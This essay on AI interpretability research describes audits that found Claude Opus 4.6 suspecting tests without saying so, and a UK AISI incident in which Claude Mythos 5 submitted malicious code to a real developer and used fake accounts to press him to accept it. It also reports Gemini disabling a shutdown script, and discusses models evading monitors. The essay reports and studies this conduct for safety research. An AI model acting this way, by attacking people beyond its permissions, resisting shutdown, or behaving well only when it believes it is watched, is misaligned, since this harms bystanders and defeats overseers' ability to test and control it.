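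The most important finding was that Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect tests without saying so. In Anthropic's blackmail test, it did not blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in real use.

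The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the readings changed when they should. They compared readings from tests and real use, rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, and steered the model along directions associated with test awareness. The readings changed as predicted each time, even in conversations where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

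For each conversation, they sampled 50 descriptions and counted the model as aware if any of them mentioned a test. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary conversations. But it flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests for AI models, so false alarms seem to be rare on that kind of text.

The meaning of the readings on the tests themselves is less clear. On well-known benchmarks, the descriptions sometimes included the benchmark's name, but a model can recognise the format of an exam question without suspecting that anyone is checking its honesty. The network that writes the descriptions is also a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might recognise a staged scenario from the activations and add the suspicion itself. Testing with more realistic scenarios can't rule this out, because they would make such additions rarer too.

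A smaller experiment in the same study supports the readings by intervening on the model. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. So, at least in this artificial case, the description captured something that affected the model's choice.

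Anthropic then released Opus 4.6. None of these findings is known to have affected that decision, but they did influence the safety work around the release. The language finding led researchers to faulty training data. The model's system card, the safety report published with it, has a section on tests that researchers repeated while suppressing the internal signs of test awareness. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 discusses test awareness as part of the case that the model could not have undermined its own safety assessment.

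### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 122 runs of seven models, and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

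In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to solve its task by permitted means and inferred that the target network took software from a public code repository. The repository belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the repository and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer never accepted it, and AISI found no actual harm.

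Mythos 5 had written that the people it was attacking were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was real and unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it about the developer.

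After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the developer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of instructions for Claude that the developer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task.

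This investigation relied on the models' behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions. The researchers varied one factor at a time, repeated each condition and compared several models, which case reports on activations often don't do. Its weakness is that much of the evidence comes from the models' own words, and Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify these. But they also say they could not have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning.

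Evidence from inside the model might help answer two open questions: whether Mythos 5 represented the developer as a real person while writing the opposite, and why newer models behave better. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum, but AISI can't rule out that newer models simply recognise the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The readings from the Opus 4.6 audit were meant to address this kind of question, but they would have to show whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test, not only that it recognised it.

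AISI and Anthropic changed their testing practices without waiting for an explanation of the attack. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. Engineers can build such an environment without knowing why Mythos 5 attacked.

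### What selected cases leave out

Case studies usually don't report how many other cases yielded nothing. Lindsey and colleagues are unusual in giving a rough figure, which implies that they learned little from about three in four prompts. Suppose auditors read the activations from 200 puzzling conversations, find a plausible cause in 20, and confirm it in 4. A report on those 4 would be accurate, but readers could easily overestimate how often the tool works.

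Anthropic also builds the models and the tools. Its researchers have access that outsiders lack, but they have reasons to want the tools to work, and nobody outside the company can repeat an analysis of Claude's activations without its permission. Code and trained tools for open models only partly solve this problem, since a method that works on an open model may not work on Claude.

The audits also seldom have a comparison group of auditors who investigate the same behaviour without the tool. Without one, nobody can tell what the tool added. The comparison matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that chatbots could guess the published causes of several behaviours from a short description. A company could run the comparison quite cheaply by randomly assigning each new puzzle to auditors with or without access to activations, and recording how many causes each group confirms and how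 long it takes.

### Finding nothing in part of a computation

Cases like these are more useful for showing that a mechanism exists than for showing that it doesn't. Researchers can find a circuit and confirm it by intervention even if they can't explain the rest of the model. But if they find no sign of deception, it could still be present in the part they failed to explain. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

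Suppose auditors can explain 30% of a computation and find no deceptive circuit there. Before the audit, they thought there was a 10% chance that the computation contained one. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and they would certainly recognise it in the part they can explain, there is a 70% chance of missing it. The chance that it exists is now

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7.2%

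The audit has barely changed the answer, and less favourable assumptions change it even less:

| Coverage and assumptions | Chance that a deceptive circuit exists |
|---|---|
| Before the audit | 10% |
| 30% explained, and auditors recognise only half of such circuits | 8.6% |
| 30% explained, but only a 10% chance that such a circuit would be in that part | 9.1% |
| 95% explained, circuit equally likely to be anywhere, always recognised | 0.6% |

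The third row may be the most realistic. Tools work best on common features with familiar names, so the explained part of a model is not a random sample. An attribution graph would omit a circuit that depends on where attention heads attend, however many features the graph contained.

These percentages can also measure the wrong thing. A tool that accounts for 99% of the variation in activations on ordinary text might still miss a mechanism that is active on one text in a million, because it would contribute almost nothing to that variation. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger needs to know how much of the model's rare behaviour the tool covers, and nobody can calculate that from ordinary text.

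### Medicine and accident investigation

Defenders of case reports can reply that other fields have learned a great deal from single cases. The first published report of the disease now called AIDS, by American health officials in June 1981, described five young men in Los Angeles with a rare kind of pneumonia. It had no comparison group, and waiting for one would have been a mistake. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators identified the cause without a random sample of crashes. They put another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal failed.

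Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method's value, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

This is a good defence of publishing cases, and the language-switching case shows that a case can lead investigators to a real fault. But doctors followed the 1981 report with larger studies that compared patients with healthy people, and the Comet investigators reproduced the failure in a water tank before they settled on its cause. AISI's experiments with edited summaries are closer to that test than most published readings of activations are.

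Crash investigators also don't usually work for the aircraft's manufacturer, and airlines can't choose which crashes to report. AI companies have begun to accept outside investigation of incidents. AISI is sharing the Mythos 5 transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. For a separate group of incidents, Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period in question and allowed employees to share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. No similar arrangement covers audits in which a company's interpretability tools found nothing or produced a finding that turned out to be wrong.

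## Why leading research teams changed their aims

Researchers who build interpretability tools know about the unpublished failures that case reports leave out, so their opinion of the tools is evidence that outsiders can't easily collect. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, and a year later Anthropic's team announced a similar shift.

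These judgements carry extra weight because they go against the researchers' own past work. Neel Nanda and Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote DeepMind's statement with six others, had earlier reverse-engineered small networks that do modular addition or combine permutations. But a team can drop a goal because it is impossible, because it is slow, or because other work matters more, and only the first would show that the critics were right about the science. The two teams also influenced each other. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic commented on a draft of DeepMind's statement, and the statement's main example is his team's work.

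### DeepMind's change of course

That example, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

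The researchers needed only one pair of prompts to make this vector, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless here.

The 8% is hard to interpret because the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, and so caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team mentions this possibility but doesn't think it happened. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Either the model still suspected a test in those cases without saying so, or the vector that produced the 8% did more than remove the suspicion. Researchers could check for the second possibility by applying that vector where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

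The team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, its own included, and gives several technical reasons:

- Autoencoders still reconstruct activations with large errors. Bigger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones had left over, so the errors aren't just interference between overlapping features.
- When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to read.
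- Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold long conversations. An explanation of how a model picks one token covers very little of this.
- Researchers can train networks that are easier to understand from the start, but the DeepMind team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, mostly trying to get a better reconstruction from fewer active features. It could measure improvement, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of that year. He learned more once the team tested autoencoders on specific tasks. They were useful for finding unexpected hypotheses, but they performed worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

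### Tasks that can show a researcher is wrong

DeepMind's remedy is to tie each project to a "North Star" and a "proxy task". The North Star is a goal that would help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. The proxy task is something researchers can measure now, such as suppressing test awareness in a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

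For a project that aims at understanding, the task need not be practical and can simply be a prediction that might fail. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it was also quite good at correcting itself. They suspected that training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, since the base model could already do it.

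To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should backtrack. They triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The experiment is a better test than a convincing description of a feature, because the combination would have gained little if the base model had lacked the skill.

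The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they stopped there without examining any activations. The evaluation group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

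A familiar weakness of proxy tasks is that researchers can get good at them without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that only recognises explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss a careful liar. The DeepMind team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways someone could succeed at the task without advancing the goal. It also advises them to stop exploring after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that would test what they have found. They can continue exploring if they see signs of progress, but this should be a deliberate choice.

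Lindsey's team instead follows its curiosity and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Its work on test awareness began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. DeepMind's researchers accept that this approach has worked unusually well, but they attribute its success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

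### Objections to the pragmatic approach

In a comment below the statement, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning research around its expected impact drives people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them. Ngo wants research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a safety method will work, because he thinks researchers are otherwise relying on luck.

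Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, which can greatly reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence. In its statement, the team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But because curiosity already attracts plenty of people to basic science, the team thinks the next researcher choosing a project should probably do something more practical.

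The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle this, because the people who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing have mostly been forgotten. But the objection has some merit when applied to the two-week limit. Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, for instance, had no obvious practical task to justify it.

Another critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the approach combines the disadvantages of both alternatives. Researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but others judge their results against methods that don't require that work. Only work that beats the baseline then survives, whether or not it produced any understanding. This could happen to new tools. The criticism fits projects like the backtracking experiment less well, because the task there tests an explanation, and the DeepMind team says that comparing methods matters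 less in such cases.

### Anthropic's shift

Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, using other levels of description to study how models think.

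According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production to look for misbehaviour that the model doesn't mention in its writing. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable monitor can still be worth running if its mistakes differ from those of other checks. Suppose reading a model's written reasoning misses 20 out of 100 cases of misbehaviour, and an internal monitor misses 50. Only about 10 will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but the internal monitor adds nothing if it misses the same 20. Its value therefore depends on how well it detects the cases the other checks miss, which are also the cases for which researchers have the fewest known answers.

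Amodei had hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models. Anthropic now uses internal monitors in real products, which is more than most critics would have expected, but their builders don't yet trust them to detect most problems.

### Urgency and disappointment

The teams' reasons support different conclusions about the science. Urgency could justify a change of aims even if reverse-engineering were going well, because a sound research programme can still take too long, whereas disappointing results would matter even if researchers had decades.

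| Reason for the change | Team | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI may arrive within 2–5 years | DeepMind | Urgency |
| Models do more of their thinking without writing it down | Anthropic | Urgency |
| Companies have to explain serious incidents to the public | Anthropic | Urgency |
| Current models show behaviours, such as test awareness, that earlier ones lacked | DeepMind | New opportunity |
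| A complete account of mechanisms is hard to reach | Both | Disappointment |
| Better scores on the old measures taught researchers little | DeepMind | Disappointment |

Lindsey emphasises urgency more than DeepMind does. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and developers want to anticipate how training will affect later behaviour. DeepMind's researchers write that they would want quick feedback from measurable tasks even if AGI were 20 years away.

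Introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, Wiblin summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In its milder statement, the DeepMind team says that it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and that reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several.

### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than his team. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a fault in a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a small clue, which can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect it, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding mechanisms would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour,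 for example when a model may be scheming.

He also argues that engineers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future models. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the problem goes away.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. He proposes two measures:

1. Replace a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations of its features, and see how much worse it performs.
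2. Replace activations that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant or interchangeable, and see whether the behaviour survives.

By the strictest versions of such tests, Gao wrote, every existing technique scored "precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker ones. This is a striking admission from a defender of the field, but it also answers part of the charge of alchemy. A programme that can state a test and fail it completely is at least making claims that could be wrong. (Goodfire later ran a milder version of the first test on single neurons, with the partial success described earlier.)

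Gao cites his team's work on circuit sparsity, in which they train new models with very few connections, as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers had identified a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads that a language model uses to choose the right name in a simple sentence. With 64 channels per head, the circuit contained over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP layers. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and the circuits pass a slightly stricter test.

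The comparison is uneven because the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model, while Gao's team built its models to be simple. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. His next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, which is modest by current standards. Researchers might then learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

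A commenter beneath the post doubted that "full understanding" is a coherent goal:

1. If it means that a person can hold the whole model in mind, it is impossible, because models absorb too much detail from the world.
2. If it means that a person can answer any particular question given enough time, they still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer.
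3. If it means only that the answers are more reliable than those from simpler methods, it is unclear how the goal differs from pragmatic interpretability.

The third step is the weakest, because it could matter a great deal how much more reliable the answers are. Another commenter argued that simple internal monitors will become less useful as developers rely on them, since selecting models that pass a monitor also favours models that evade it. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. The first commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

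Goodfire is more optimistic than Gao, who says full understanding might not be possible. It argues in *on optimism for interpretability* that engineers can make the most advanced AI systems understandable, and that the open question is whether they can do so before superintelligent models are in wide use. Cammarata thinks his findings about neurons improve the odds. If he is right, some of DeepMind's disappointment was with autoencoders rather than with reverse-engineering itself. Other obstacles remain, such as the way models compensate for disabled parts.

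Goodfire is also a company selling this vision. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest shows that ambitious interpretability still attracts powerful backers, but it is weak evidence that the findings are correct.

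### A field with several goals

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were describing six "research orientations" with different goals and assumptions. The examples below are earlier cases that seem to fit each one.

| Orientation | Goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems, measured by proxy tasks | Suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 |
| Ambitious | Understand mechanisms completely | Explaining how a network does modular addition |
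| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Following the circular method as it formed during training |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behaviour | Tracing unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data |
| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | A copy of a model describing that model's activations |
| Automated | Use automation to make more discoveries | AI agents that experiment on neurons and describe them |

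These goals overlap, but a result can meet one and fail another. The vector for test awareness was useful to auditors but explained almost nothing about how Sonnet recognises a test. The account of modular addition explained the mechanism but was of little use to auditors. Asking whether "interpretability works" therefore makes little sense without specifying the goal.

The announcements also don't show that all researchers have changed their aims. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, in a field that Wiblin puts at hundreds of people. A companion page, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, lists 33 papers on reverse-engineering, compared with 11 on detecting lies and deception and 9 on extracting a model's hidden knowledge. The categories are loose, but reverse-engineering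 was still popular.

### How much this concedes to the critics

Dan Hendrycks, who had called the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided, thanked Nanda in the comments under DeepMind's statement and said that "most people pivot quietly". He thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable" and blamed it on the field's excessive reverence for Chris Olah.

DeepMind's researchers have moved close to Hendrycks's position on complete understanding. They now think that networks have some clear structure, which shows the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The field's successes came from studying the clear structure. It has made little progress on the rules of thumb, which are the kind of detail that Hendrycks and Hiscott expected short explanations to miss.

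But in the backtracking experiment, the clear structure was enough to predict what a new combination of models would do. Researchers who give up on explaining the whole network can still make testable claims about parts of it, and DeepMind's standards for such claims have become stricter. The team no longer puts much trust in the finding that a feature has some causal effect and appears to represent test awareness. It wants an effect that can be stated without the field's own concepts, such as a change in how often a model blackmails people. Another commenter in the same discussion welcomed this, quoting the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that paradigms win acceptance by solving a few problems that researchers consider acute.

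The charge of alchemy was also about theory, and the new approach has less to offer there. The DeepMind team classes the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as a use of model internals, not as interpretability, because its purpose was control. The team is sure that better methods of suppressing test awareness exist, but writes that it doesn't know what they are or how to find them except by trying things on proxy tasks. Rahimi complained in 2017 about a field that found its methods in much the same way. DeepMind's researchers would probably reply that they can test a vector on each new model before relying on it. That works as long as they can tell when the vector has failed, which is difficult if the model has learned to hide its suspicion that it is being tested.
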